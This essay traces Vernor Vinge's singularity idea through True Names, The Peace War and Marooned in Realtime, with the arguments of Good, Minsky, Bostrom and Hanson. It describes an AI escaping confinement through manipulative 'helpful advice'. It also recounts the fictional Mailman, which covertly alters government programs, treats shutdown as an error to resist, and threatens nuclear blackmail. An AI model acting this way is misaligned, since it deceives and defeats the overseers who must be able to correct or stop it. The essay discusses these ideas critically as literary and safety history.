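# Vernor Vinge's early singularity fiction, 1981–1986: True Names, The Peace War and Marooned in Realtime

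## How Vinge came to the idea of a singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. He gave the word "Singularity" the meaning it now has in talk about AI: the point at which minds smarter than humans drive events and humans can no longer understand or predict them. Three of his stories from the 1980s deal with such minds, or with a world that has somehow been spared them or lost to them:

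- *True Names* (1981), a novella in which skilled computer users who meet in a shared virtual world come up against a hidden adversary.
- *The Peace War* (1984), a novel about a world whose rulers have halted technical progress.
- *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), its sequel, whose characters reach the far future and find the rest of humanity gone.

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in public in 1982 and in print in January 1983, after *True Names* but before the two novels. He therefore wrote the novella without a named theory to illustrate. By the time he wrote the novels, he had the theory and needed a way to tell stories despite it.

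### A mind smarter than the writer

A novelist can describe a character who is stronger or richer than anyone alive without being strong or rich. Superior intelligence is harder to write, because if a character makes a brilliant plan, the plan has to appear on the page, and the writer has to think of it first.

According to Ramshackle Vampire's blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), Vinge's first attempt at a story was about a human with a computer-enhanced mind, but his younger sister talked him into writing about a chimpanzee instead. The result was "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to roughly human intelligence through surgery and a wireless link between his brain and a large database. He accidentally gets access to the US government's main files, asks for everything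 in them, and learns, among other things, that he has just committed a federal crime. He escapes, works out from scattered facts who the local Soviet spies are, and nearly reaches the limit of the wireless link's range before the army catches him.

"Bookworm, Run!" is about intelligence amplification, which means making an existing mind more capable by linking it closely to computers, as opposed to building a separate artificial one. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* lists it next to an older story on the theme, Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962). Choosing a chimpanzee was clever, because an amplified chimpanzee is about as intelligent as the reader. Norman knows far more than any person could, but a person can follow every deduction he makes. The story ends with a hint of an arms race, since the captured spies know of a similar Soviet experiment on a dog.

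Vinge offered John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. Campbell sent it back with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." He was making a point about craft. Ramshackle Vampire infers further that if people cannot understand one such character, they cannot understand a society of them, and treats Vinge's later work as building on that idea. This is a reader's reconstruction, but it is plausible because when Vinge wrote about the Singularity in 1983, he presented it partly as a problem for science fiction writers.

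### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge later credited two people with reaching parts of the idea before him. He recalled in 2001 that he had looked into precursors for a talk NASA asked him to give in 1992 or 1993, and he said he had "discovered" Good's paper.

The older of the two was the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 memorial article, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever faster technical progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well behaved, as with 1/x at zero. Near an essential singularity, the function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. Nobody can tell from Ulam's one sentence whether von Neumann meant the term that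 strictly.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea even further back, to the historian Henry Adams. Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to look like a vertical line by 2025 at the latest.

Vinge found in von Neumann the word "singularity" and the idea of a future that present-day people cannot know, but he disagreed about the cause. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and that ordinary progress, however fast, would only produce more technical riches than people could absorb. Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than human essential to the singularity.

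In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good had described the cause Vinge wanted, which Good called an intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

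Good's argument, as he stated it, doesn't establish how large the improvements would be when machines design better machines. If each improvement were half as big as the one before, the total would be only twice the first, and there would be no explosion. A runaway requires gains that don't shrink too quickly. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a related point in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Present systems can improve parts of their own machinery, he says, but they work towards objectives that people supply. He thinks those who predict an explosion should explain how the process would produce new concepts and keep itself going. He is right that they should explain this, but the lack of an explanation doesn't make an explosion impossible.

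Vinge thought Good had correctly described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had avoided its consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### The panel and the column

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to a panel he sat on in 1982. It was held at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, as he told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge* (2003). In another interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he named the other panelists he remembered: the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. His argument there was roughly that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world. Earlier inventions had done that too, and although nobody foresaw all their consequences, people could understand them once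 they arrived. Superhuman intelligence would be different, because new ideas would no longer come from people, and what happened next would be unintelligible to them. He thought the word occurred to him as he was speaking, and that the name was his only contribution that made much difference.

All of this is Vinge's own recollection, two decades or more after the event. The print record starts a few months after the panel, in January 1983, when the popular science magazine *Omni* ran a piece by Vinge of about 900 words in its "First Word" opinion slot. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records no earlier use of the word in this sense. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

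Vinge began the column's central passage with a prediction: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When that happens, he wrote, human history will reach a kind of singularity, a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people will no longer be able to understand the world. He believed this prospect already haunted a number of science fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. A writer who set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

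Vinge meant that last remark as practical advice, though it sounds like a joke. Twenty years later he told Blaschke that a huge disaster was one of the obvious work-arounds for a writer in his position, and that in other people's hard science fiction you can often spot the device that keeps superhuman minds out of the story. *The Peace War*, published the year after the column, has such a device in its premise.

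In Lightspeed, Vinge explains that in general relativity only a few kinds of information can get out of a black hole. Strictly, that limit applies at the event horizon, the boundary around the hole, while the singularity is at the centre, where the equations break down. Vinge used the image to say both that people on this side of a technological singularity cannot see across it and that their models stop working there.

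Vinge later used a more everyday comparison to explain the first of these. If Mark Twain were brought into the 21st century, someone could explain it to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy himself. The same explanation would be useless to a goldfish, which lacks the intelligence to understand it. People could understand the world after every earlier invention, as Twain could with some explanation, but superhuman intelligence would leave them as unable to understand it as the goldfish.

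The goldfish comparison conveys the claim well, but it assumes the point in dispute, that the gap would be like the one between a goldfish and a human. It also conflates failing to understand something with being unable to predict anything about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He separated very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and doubted the last even if the first two held. Unpredictability in Vinge's sense means that nothing can be known about the later world. If people really believed that, they would have no reason to try to make the change go well, since they could not connect anything they did now with anything that happened afterwards. Bostrom thought some things could be foreseen, for instance that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light,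 and that its values would depend on who built it and whether they made a mistake.

Vinge himself partly conceded this point. He liked to quote a friend in robotics who accepted everything except the claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend argued that it would make sense to anyone whose own intelligence increased along the way, and intended to be one of those people. On this view, the future would be unintelligible only to people who stayed as they were.

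### Did the column claim that the Singularity was inevitable?

Fisher and Severini describe the column as the first published statement that the Singularity is inevitable. They note that, in Vinge's view, how it would come about "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

It is fair to say that Vinge wrote in January 1983 as if the singularity were inevitable, but less fair to say this of the view he later defended. His phrases "We will soon create" and "when this happens" leave no room for an "if", whereas I. J. Good, eighteen years earlier, had offered only better-than-even odds. But Vinge gives no reason in that passage why the singularity could not fail to happen, and he even allows an exception, since a bad enough nuclear war would keep the world understandable. In 1993 he wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and he repeated that wording to the magazine Reason.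 In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he calls his claim very narrow: *if* people ever make machines as smart as humans, then machines smarter than any human are only a small step further.

Klainerman calls the same column the true origin of today's warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but the passage he quotes is about comprehension and describes no deaths. Vinge did raise extinction later, in his 1993 essay.

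### The argument of 1993

Vinge wrote that essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. What had been a prediction in *Omni* now had reasons attached. He began with four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
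3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought having several routes was a reason for confidence, since one could fail without ruling out the others. But by his own account the first three all depend on computer hardware continuing to improve, so they are less independent than that suggests. He wrote that if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, rather than the three that optimists estimated. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up. Fisher and Severini class the essay as an argument that the transformation must come, which leaves out this scenario.

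Vinge argued that competition would make the singularity impossible to stop, if it was possible at all. Fisher and Severini point out that this argument was new in 1993. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first, even if every government understands and fears the danger. The argument is strong against a ban by one country but much weaker against a ban that all the competitors keep and can verify, which Vinge did not address separately. The only ban he mentions comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

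Vinge also did not think people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour less restricted models. Intelligence amplification seemed to him easier than pure AI, and he had hoped it would be safer, but he ended up unsure. It might create a sinister elite, and people have millions of years of evolved competitiveness that a mind built from scratch might lack. He still thought people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he compared this to setting off an avalanche, where it may not be clear which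 way to push.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising this sort of thing within thirty years.

The essay distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, a distinction that goes back to Campbell's letter. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind, as a human differs from a dog, and a thousand years of a dog's thinking at high speed might never produce one human insight. A novelist can fake a weakly superhuman character by spending a month on a plan that the character forms in a second, but Campbell had said nobody could write a strongly superhuman one.

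## True Names: a hidden artificial intelligence and two amplified humans

Vinge got the idea for *True Names* from a joke he made to a stranger. He told Wired that in 1978 or 1979 his university acquired a small computer with a few dial-in lines, and he bought a terminal and a slow modem to work from home. One day another user started a conversation with him through a program called Talk, and each tried to find out who the other was. Vinge finally said he had to go because he was really a personality simulator. After hanging up, he realized he had just lived a science fiction story. *True Risks?*, by the historian Janet Abbate, quotes a later version in which he also warned the stranger that if he kept talking, his artificial nature would become obvious.

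Vinge used both parts of the joke in *True Names* (1981), where nobody on the network knows who anybody else is and a program gives itself away if it talks for too long. According to the dates at the end of the novella, he wrote it between June 1979 and January 1980.

### The Other Plane and the capture of Mr. Slippery

Roger Pollack lives in the woods of Northern California in the 21st century and writes "participation novels", interactive stories that the police call games. As Mr. Slippery, he belongs to the Coven, a club of expert hackers, or "warlocks", who play expensive pranks on banks and government departments. One warlock, Robin Hood, cut federal tax revenue by three per cent in a year.

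The Coven meets on the Other Plane, a shared virtual world through which skilled users operate real computer networks. Pollack gets there by sticking five electrodes to his scalp and letting his attention drift. The link carries about 50,000 baud, less than a flat video picture needs. Vinge explains in *True Names* that this could be enough because the electrodes only supply faint cues, which the user's imagination turns into a swamp, cold air and wet boots, as a reader makes a scene out of a few dozen words. The scenery represents parts of the real networks. A row of stones across the swamp stands for a chain of programs leading from one network to the next, and a traveller who steps wrong drops back into the real world. Some warlocks argue that spells and castles suit the human mind better than files and protocols do. Mr. Slippery thinks they have a point, but that people use the magic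 mainly because it is a lot of fun.

A warlock's weakness is the true name, the legal identity behind the persona. Erythrina is the ablest member of the Coven, except perhaps for Robin Hood. She has learned the true name of a colleague, a life-insurance salesman from Peoria, and can read everything he sends or receives.

The story opens as government agents arrive at Pollack's house, having learned his true name. They found it by watching artists and novelists rather than by breaking his encryption. After months without success, they had reasoned that some people in those fields would have both the talent and the taste for this sort of crime. Virginia, the officer in charge, could send him to prison or take away his licence to use a computer, in a society where 98 per cent of jobs need one. Instead, she wants him to spy on his Coven, because the government is afraid of a member known as "the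 Mailman".

For thirty years the government has let programs allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy, and somebody has been altering those programs. Officials noticed only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and these no longer matched the computer records. Investigators can check the programs directly only in the older departments, where about thirty per cent show tampering, and they can't tell who benefits.

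### The hunt and the battle

The Mailman appears in the Coven's castle as a teleprinter in a corner. A member types a message, and an hour or a week later the machine prints an answer of up to several thousand words. The others found this dull until DON.MAC, a middling hacker who appears as a robot, started working with the Mailman and grew rich. The Mailman says that they arranged a coup in Venezuela and that DON.MAC now runs the country in person. The insurance salesman has also joined and expects a country of his own.

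Erythrina thinks DON.MAC is dead. She has watched him for two thousand hours without finding a living person behind the image, and she suspects that the Mailman recruits warlocks, learns their true names and kills them. She concludes from the delays that the Mailman must be at least half an hour away by radio, probably in the asteroid belt, and so isn't human. She reasons that aliens could invade with one small ship, by waiting until their victims depended on computers and then quietly taking over the computers. Her theory is wrong, although it fits every fact the two of them have.

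Virginia's superiors are frightened enough to give the pair access to federal systems. They start searching the records of space transmissions for the Mailman's signals. Mr. Slippery soon notices that he can take over hundreds of other people's processors, and he does so after checking that he isn't disturbing air traffic control or hospital life support. Erythrina does much the same. Within three minutes they have searched five years of transmissions and found nothing. They then take over all the non-critical computing on the main North American networks. Ten million phone calls and the continent's entire video output pour painfully into their two human minds at once. Mr. Slippery panics until Erythrina tells him to use the processors as well as the inputs. He has the machines sort the input, much as parts of the brain process sensory information before it reaches awareness. When he regains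 control, the human he used to be is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

They then absorb computers in Europe and Asia, followed by the American military's. The government now tries to kill Pollack. He redirects the helicopters with a small part of his attention, and they empty their weapons into the Pacific. But something too strong for him already controls an orbital laser that is aiming at his house. Erythrina destroys it with another laser, and she and Pollack face DON.MAC, which has grown enormous.

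DON.MAC proposes an alliance, arguing that the three of them have more in common with each other than with any government, and that the government can't risk letting Pollack live now that it has seen what he can do. Pollack finds the argument chillingly sensible. To show what they could do together, DON.MAC detonates three warheads in their silos in Utah. Erythrina, who has been studying DON.MAC, notices a certain lack of imagination. As she says that nobody is behind the mask, DON.MAC blacks out her suburb of Providence, and losing her connections affects her much as a massive stroke would. She can still reach Pollack over a faint voice link. To reconnect her, he has to aim a military antenna at her building, so she must tell him her true name, Debby Charteris, and her address. She hesitates, tells him, and comes back in time to save him.

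The two amplified humans take DON.MAC apart and scramble hundreds of trillions of bytes of code whose purpose they can't work out. By then they control every connected computer on or near the Earth, and they consider ruling. Erythrina simulates a takeover and finds that they would have to destroy four to six major cities, perhaps more, and set up a secret police. They would end up worse than the government they replaced, so they surrender.

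Ten weeks later the world economy is in a depression and Pollack is repairing federal databases under supervision. The government forbids him to meet Erythrina on the Other Plane and lets only one of them in at a time, so that it always has the other in reserve. Then an old friend in the Coven tells him that something like the Mailman is still active, and that its style is Erythrina's. Pollack secretly orders a pistol and travels to Providence, where teenagers working as building police confiscate it. Erythrina is Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who began as a keypunch operator, later worked on missile-defence software, and has had one stroke. She tells him who the Mailman was.

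### What the Mailman was and what it wanted

The Mailman was a program that came out of a National Security Agency project, about ten years earlier, to automate the protection of computer systems. The team wrote a small core program, or "kernel", that was supposed to live inside larger systems and grow in power and awareness, whatever policies its operators set or mistakes they made. Managers cancelled the project because they saw the parallel with Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power. The program was also slow and expensive. Erythrina guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy behind. It could run unattended, and it grew as the networks grew.

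The delay that made her think of asteroids came from a shortage of computing power. The Mailman needed hours of processing for seconds of self-awareness, so it could not converse in real time, and it hid this by treating every conversation as correspondence. Simpler programs such as DON.MAC handled whatever had to be quick. Erythrina estimates that the Mailman was aware for a total of fifteen or twenty hours in several years of running. This is consistent with its slow processing, since at an hour of computing per second of awareness, fifteen to twenty hours of awareness would take six to eight years.

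Vinge returned to this idea in his 1993 essay on the Singularity, where he considered whether people could build a human-level mind on hardware weaker than a brain if they accepted an artificial being that was "literally slow". His note at those words refers to *True Names*. (The revised text, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), keeps the phrase without the note.) He called the possibility far-fetched and expected the software to take so many false starts that hardware would be well past the brain's power before any machine became self-aware. If he was right, a real Mailman would have computing power to spare and would show no telltale delay.

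The Mailman's offers and threats are the only direct evidence of what it wants. The rest comes from Erythrina, who pieced it together from the wreckage. She says the Mailman was doing what it was designed to do, which was to protect the System from everyone, "even its owners". She suspects it would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail on the rest of the world. Her explanation is short but good, because the designers wanted a program that would keep growing in spite of its operators' mistakes, and such a program would treat an attempt to shut it down as another mistake. It doesn't have to hate anyone or rebel against its instructions. Among other things, Vinge doesn't explain why a coup in Venezuela counts as protecting computer systems, or how a mind that has been awake for less than a day became so good at playing on human vanity.

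The Mailman becomes more powerful by occupying more machines. Nothing in Erythrina's account has it designing a better version of itself, so it is not an example of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. It changes decisions a little at a time inside departments that trust their software, and it gets human help by promising people what they already want. The investigators catch it mostly by luck, because a few records were stored where no program could reach them.

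### A human mind spread over the machines

The two warlocks become superhuman by intelligence amplification, and Vinge describes it from the inside, which Campbell had told him nobody could do. Vinge does this by describing what Mr. Slippery perceives and saying little about what he thinks. Mr. Slippery notices every cheque anyone cashes and sees the Earth's halo of hydrogen in ultraviolet, but a reader can follow his tactics in the battle. He is like a person with a million eyes and plenty of time, close to what Vinge later called "weakly" superhuman. Afterwards Pollack can't recover the experience, and compares himself to a fish wondering what flying is like for a passenger.

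It is hard to say how much of this larger mind is still Pollack. Erythrina collapses when DON.MAC cuts her off, which suggests that most of her thinking was happening outside her head. Vinge never explains how a few electrodes could join the two parts into one person.

Their decision to give up power is a limited safeguard. They refuse to seize control because doing so quickly would kill millions of people, and that reason doesn't apply to someone who can do it slowly. As they gave up their power, Erythrina lagged behind Pollack. She spent those minutes studying the Mailman's remains and working out how to make its kernel accept any personality. Now, each time she visits the Other Plane, she moves a little more of herself into it. The copy will go on after her body dies. Until she designs faster processors, it will be as slow as the Mailman was.

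Erythrina tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her. He decides not to, for weak reasons. He knows and likes her, and on the way to her door he had told himself that if she were a monster he would not survive the visit. But a monster with nothing to fear from him could also let him live. She is already feeding the government's eavesdroppers a fake conversation, so keeping the two of them apart on the network has achieved nothing. Pollack reflects that every race must come to a point where its future depends on "the goodwill of one or two persons", and thanks God that it was Erythrina. The novella's amplified human is kinder than its artificial mind, the reverse of what Vinge feared in 1993.

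Erythrina says the copy is "truly me", but Vinge came to doubt that a person could survive that much growth. He told Wired that the self was like a thimbleful of indigo dye, which still turns a bathtub of water blue and is barely visible in a swimming pool, but would eventually be too diluted to see, as it would be in the Atlantic.

At the end of the novella, Pollack reflects that processors keep getting faster and memories larger, so everyone, himself included, will someday own what now takes a planet's resources. If he is right, Erythrina's power over everyone else is temporary. Abbate reports that Mark Pesce, a pioneer of virtual reality, took the ending to mean that the Singularity will come to all of humanity and not just to an elite. Pollack's hopeful prediction leaves out two difficulties. Erythrina will have the faster processors too, and intends to design them, so the others may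 never catch up. If they do, each of them will have the kind of power that, as DON.MAC pointed out, would have let three minds exterminate the human race.

### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of Vinge's novella. His shorter reworking, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (October 1984), makes much the same case but reverses the order of two points.

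In the printed afterword, Minsky starts with how people use symbols to cope with things they don't understand. If an architect invented an utterly strange way of getting from one place to another, he says, every visitor would use it correctly without knowing how it worked, as long as it had a knob and an EXIT sign. He thinks people run their own minds this way. Someone out walking decides to turn without knowing that the body first tips towards the inside of the turn. In his view, the conscious part of the mind picks symbols from a menu and leaves the work to machinery it can't see, which makes Vinge's warlocks a realistic portrait of everybody.

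He then applies this to computers. The days of programming "as we know it, are numbered", he writes, because people will soon state what they want, by description, gesture or example, and other programs will write the code. He sees three risks in that:

- People fool themselves about what they want. They assume that they have clear wishes somewhere inside and only need to express them better.
- Anyone who leaves the choice of means to a servant may find, too late, that the servant has misread the goal. The more methods the servant can choose from, the greater the danger.
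- The "ultimate risk" comes when people build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such programs to put their goals ahead of ours.

Minsky expects people to take that last step partly out of laziness. He says that if a genie offered us three wishes, most of us would start by asking what we want most.

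Minsky makes a good connection between his theory of symbols and his warning. A symbol is convenient because the user doesn't need to know what lies behind it, and for the same reason the user won't notice when something behind it has gone wrong. Minsky gives less support for the word "slightest". His examples are all stories, from the Sorcerer's Apprentice to the computer HAL, and he doesn't say why a small mistake should end in disaster instead of a repair. The most likely reason is that a program that keeps getting stronger may at some point be able to prevent the repair. The Mailman would have illustrated this well, but Minsky lists it as a machine with "motives of its very own", whereas Erythrina says its designers gave it the motive.

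His forecast about programming has largely come true, though it took about forty years. People now describe a program in ordinary language, and AI systems write the code. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November 2026, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. This is much closer to Minsky's last step than anything in 1984, but people are still involved.

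Looking back on the novella after about three decades, Abbate judged that self-aware programs with their own desires and the ability to act spontaneously were its only technical element that seemed nowhere near achievement. By 2026, programs carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, but nobody has settled whether any of them is aware or wants anything. In *True Names*, a program can be dangerous without being aware. DON.MAC, which had no awareness at all, set off the warheads and came within moments of killing both warlocks.

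## The Peace War and Marooned in Realtime: progress halted, then humanity gone

At the end of *True Names*, processors are getting faster and nobody can stop the trend. In *The Peace War* (1984), a small group has held back most technical progress for half a century by controlling one invention.

### A monopoly on the bobble

In 1997, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, build a machine that can surround anything in its range with a "bobble", a perfectly spherical mirror that nothing can penetrate. *Put government in a museum* (Varga, 1987) explains that a bobble can go up instantly around a weapon, a munitions factory or a capitol, and that even a nuclear explosion doesn't damage it. The laboratory's administrators realize that owning the only such machine lets them disarm everybody else. They enclose military bases, government buildings and whole cities, call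 themselves the Peace Authority and take control of most of the world. They suppress science and engineering to stay in power, and they also shut political opponents into bobbles.

The Authority has a serious case for its rule. Its founders took over a world of competing states with nuclear weapons, and if you expect such states to use those weapons sooner or later, a single unbeatable power that keeps the peace may look like the least bad choice. But under the Authority progress stops, and nobody can remove it from power.

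The ban works well against anything large or that uses a lot of power, because the Authority can see it, but badly against small electronics. People known as Tinkers build these in workshops, and by 2048 their computers are better than the Authority's. Some users link their minds to the machines. In a market scene that Worlds Without End reproduces, traders sell chess and other "symbiotic games", and an old man named Paul Naismith notices a boy, Wili, who has kept a demanding simulation going for fifteen minutes. Wili becomes his apprentice.

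Naismith invented the bobble and now lives under a false name. Around this time the first bobble opens, and the crew of an American military spacecraft comes out alive and no older than in 1997, because time stops inside a bobble. The Authority had assumed that its prisoners were dead and the enclosed weapons gone for good, but it had sent them all into the future.

Naismith also finds a way to make bobbles with very little energy by replacing most of the power with computation. This is disastrous for the Authority, because computation is the only resource its enemies have more of. In the final attack, Wili is linked to the computers and does work that no unaided person could do fast enough. The Tinkers knock out the central generator at Livermore, and the regime falls.

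The Authority owned the machine but did not control the knowledge behind it, since the inventor was still at large. It banned the method of making bobbles that needed a big plant, without knowing that a much smaller device could also make them, and with no competitors it had little reason to study its own weapon. A monopoly would last longer over a technology that always needs a big, visible plant. Even the Authority's imperfect monopoly lasted fifty years, which would be very useful to someone who only wanted a delay.

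The Peace Authority may serve the purpose that Vinge's *Omni* column gave to a nuclear war, because it halts progress at a level that a reader in 1984 can follow. This interpretation doesn't fit perfectly, since the story takes place only 64 years after publication, well within the century that Vinge thought a writer could manage.

### Witnesses from different dates

After the Authority is gone, nobody holds back progress, and little government remains. Varga reports that by the end of the 21st century the last government is New Mexico's, which survives as a sort of amusement park where tourists pay taxes and vote. Its president and some followers bobble themselves 500 years into the future and find the Earth empty.

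*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is about the people who were inside bobbles when everyone else vanished in the 23rd century, an event they call the Extinction. Two of them, Yelen and Marta Korolev, collect the rest by jumping forward through time as one bobble after another opens. The last large group comes out some 50 million years from now. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the novel, humanity then numbers about 300 people.

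Somebody then sabotages the Korolevs' equipment so that Marta stays outside while the others jump, and she grows old and dies alone. Wil Brierson, a policeman from about 2100, has to find out who did it. He can't check the most advanced machines himself, so he relies on Della Lu, a star explorer. The investigation also lets Vinge reveal what each survivor knows about the Extinction.

None of the travellers saw humanity disappear, but each brought the technology of the year he or she left. Arranged by departure date, their equipment forms a record of progress. Brierson's generation, the "low-techs", own tools that a reader can easily imagine. The "high-techs", who left about a century later, command robots by thought, make bobbles at will and don't age.

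Nearer the end, technology improves visibly within a few months. In a comment below Jo Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009), a reader recalls, without vouching for the details, two couples who left shortly before the Extinction. One expected a catastrophe and spent its life savings on the best equipment available. The other left a few months later with ordinary camping supplies from a local shop, and was far better equipped. If the reader remembers correctly, this is good evidence of rapid progress, because the better-equipped couple had spent less, and the obvious explanation is that it left later.

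The latest witness is Tunc Blumenthal, who was working near the Sun in the early 23rd century. Progress was fastest in this period, which also has the fewest witnesses. According to Ramshackle Vampire, one group of slightly superhuman people at that time worked out how to distil antimatter directly from the Sun and build a time machine, but just two years later, slightly more intelligent people found such projects boring.

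In his 1993 essay, Vinge gave a reason to expect a curve like this. Natural selection can test a change only by trying it out in the world, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such trials even faster would bring another similar jump.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this was enough. In 1998, he invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In the discussion that followed, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become much faster during the 20th century without speeding up progress much. Finney (1998) replied that computers might still have been too weak to make a difference. Hanson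 also thought that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. In that case, the curve could flatten where Vinge's is steepest.

### Aliens, war or transcendence

In *Marooned in Realtime*, the curve of technological progress breaks off without showing why humanity disappeared. Some survivors think aliens exterminated humanity, and others think people destroyed themselves. Lu and Blumenthal suggest that people grew into something far more intelligent and left.

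An alien attack would explain why everyone was lost at once, but not why the attackers failed to kill the people who kept coming out of bobbles over the next 50 million years. You can suppose that the aliens lost interest or are still waiting, but after a few such assumptions hardly any observation could count against the theory.

War would explain the ruined cities. It also fits the curve of technological progress, because weapons improved along with everything else, and a single high-tech traveller has more firepower than a 20th-century state. But wars usually leave survivors, and this one would have had to kill everyone outside a bobble, including people working far from the Earth, without leaving wreckage clear enough to confirm that a war happened.

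Transcendence best explains the curve, since it makes the acceleration and the disappearance one process. According to Ramshackle Vampire, Vinge favours this theory without saying so outright, and SF Encyclopedia also reads the novel as implying it. But the theory doesn't explain well why nobody stayed behind. In his 1998 replies Vinge suggested that the greatest superhumans might prefer to live somewhere like the surface of a neutron star, but that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in our part of the universe. The novel has no such lesser superhumans, and no ordinary people who refused to go. Either the change took everyone, willing or not, or something else happened to those who stayed.

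War and transcendence could also both explain the disappearance. Vinge imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each spying on the other and convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Both would take very big chances in the last hours, and he thought that this "might be a real extinction event". Brierson would still find a steep curve of progress and an empty planet.

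According to Varga, Vinge used the novel's afterword to predict a singularity, a change in humans that people cannot foresee but may live to see. He also wondered whether it had already happened to intelligent species elsewhere, which would explain why we hear nothing from them. Twelve years later he wrote that if intelligence tends to destroy its owners, that would explain the silence better than the Singularity does. He was probably right, because a vastly more capable species could be noticed in many more ways than a dead one.

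Vinge had good reason not to explain the Extinction. If a witness came back and explained it in terms readers could understand, it would not have been a Singularity in his sense. He had kept progress slow enough to write about in *The Peace War*, but in *Marooned in Realtime* he lets it continue unchecked and has his characters skip the period he can't describe.

This makes the novel poor evidence that the event was unknowable. The survivors don't understand the Extinction, but they also weren't there, and even an ordinary disappearance can be a mystery when there are no witnesses.

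### Would such a future be beyond understanding?

A future can be understandable even if its details are unpredictable. Meteorologists understand the weather quite well but can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. Conversely, someone who can't follow a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win.

Finney used insects to show how far prediction can go without understanding. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it avoids large animals, and it is right to, because people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do well around humans with equally crude models. People might likewise get a few simple things right about minds they could never understand, though simple rules wouldn't protect them from everything, just as avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from a bulldozer.

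Physics rules out some futures, too. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who contributed to Hanson's collection, gave the example of a 1982 result that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers derived it from facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. If the proof holds, a superintelligence can't build such a device either. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about a superintelligence's politics or economics.

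Bostrom thought that people could predict something about a superintelligence's aims, since its makers could influence them. It would have the power to keep rearranging the world to suit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was heading. He admitted that it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value. Someone who knew that the future would be full of bliss also still wouldn't know what it was like to live in it.

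By this reasoning, Brierson should ask Blumenthal what his colleagues wanted as well as what they could build. But the argument requires the builders to give their creation the values they intend. The Mailman's designers failed at this with a goal as simple as protecting computer systems, so mistakes may be a larger exception than Bostrom allowed.

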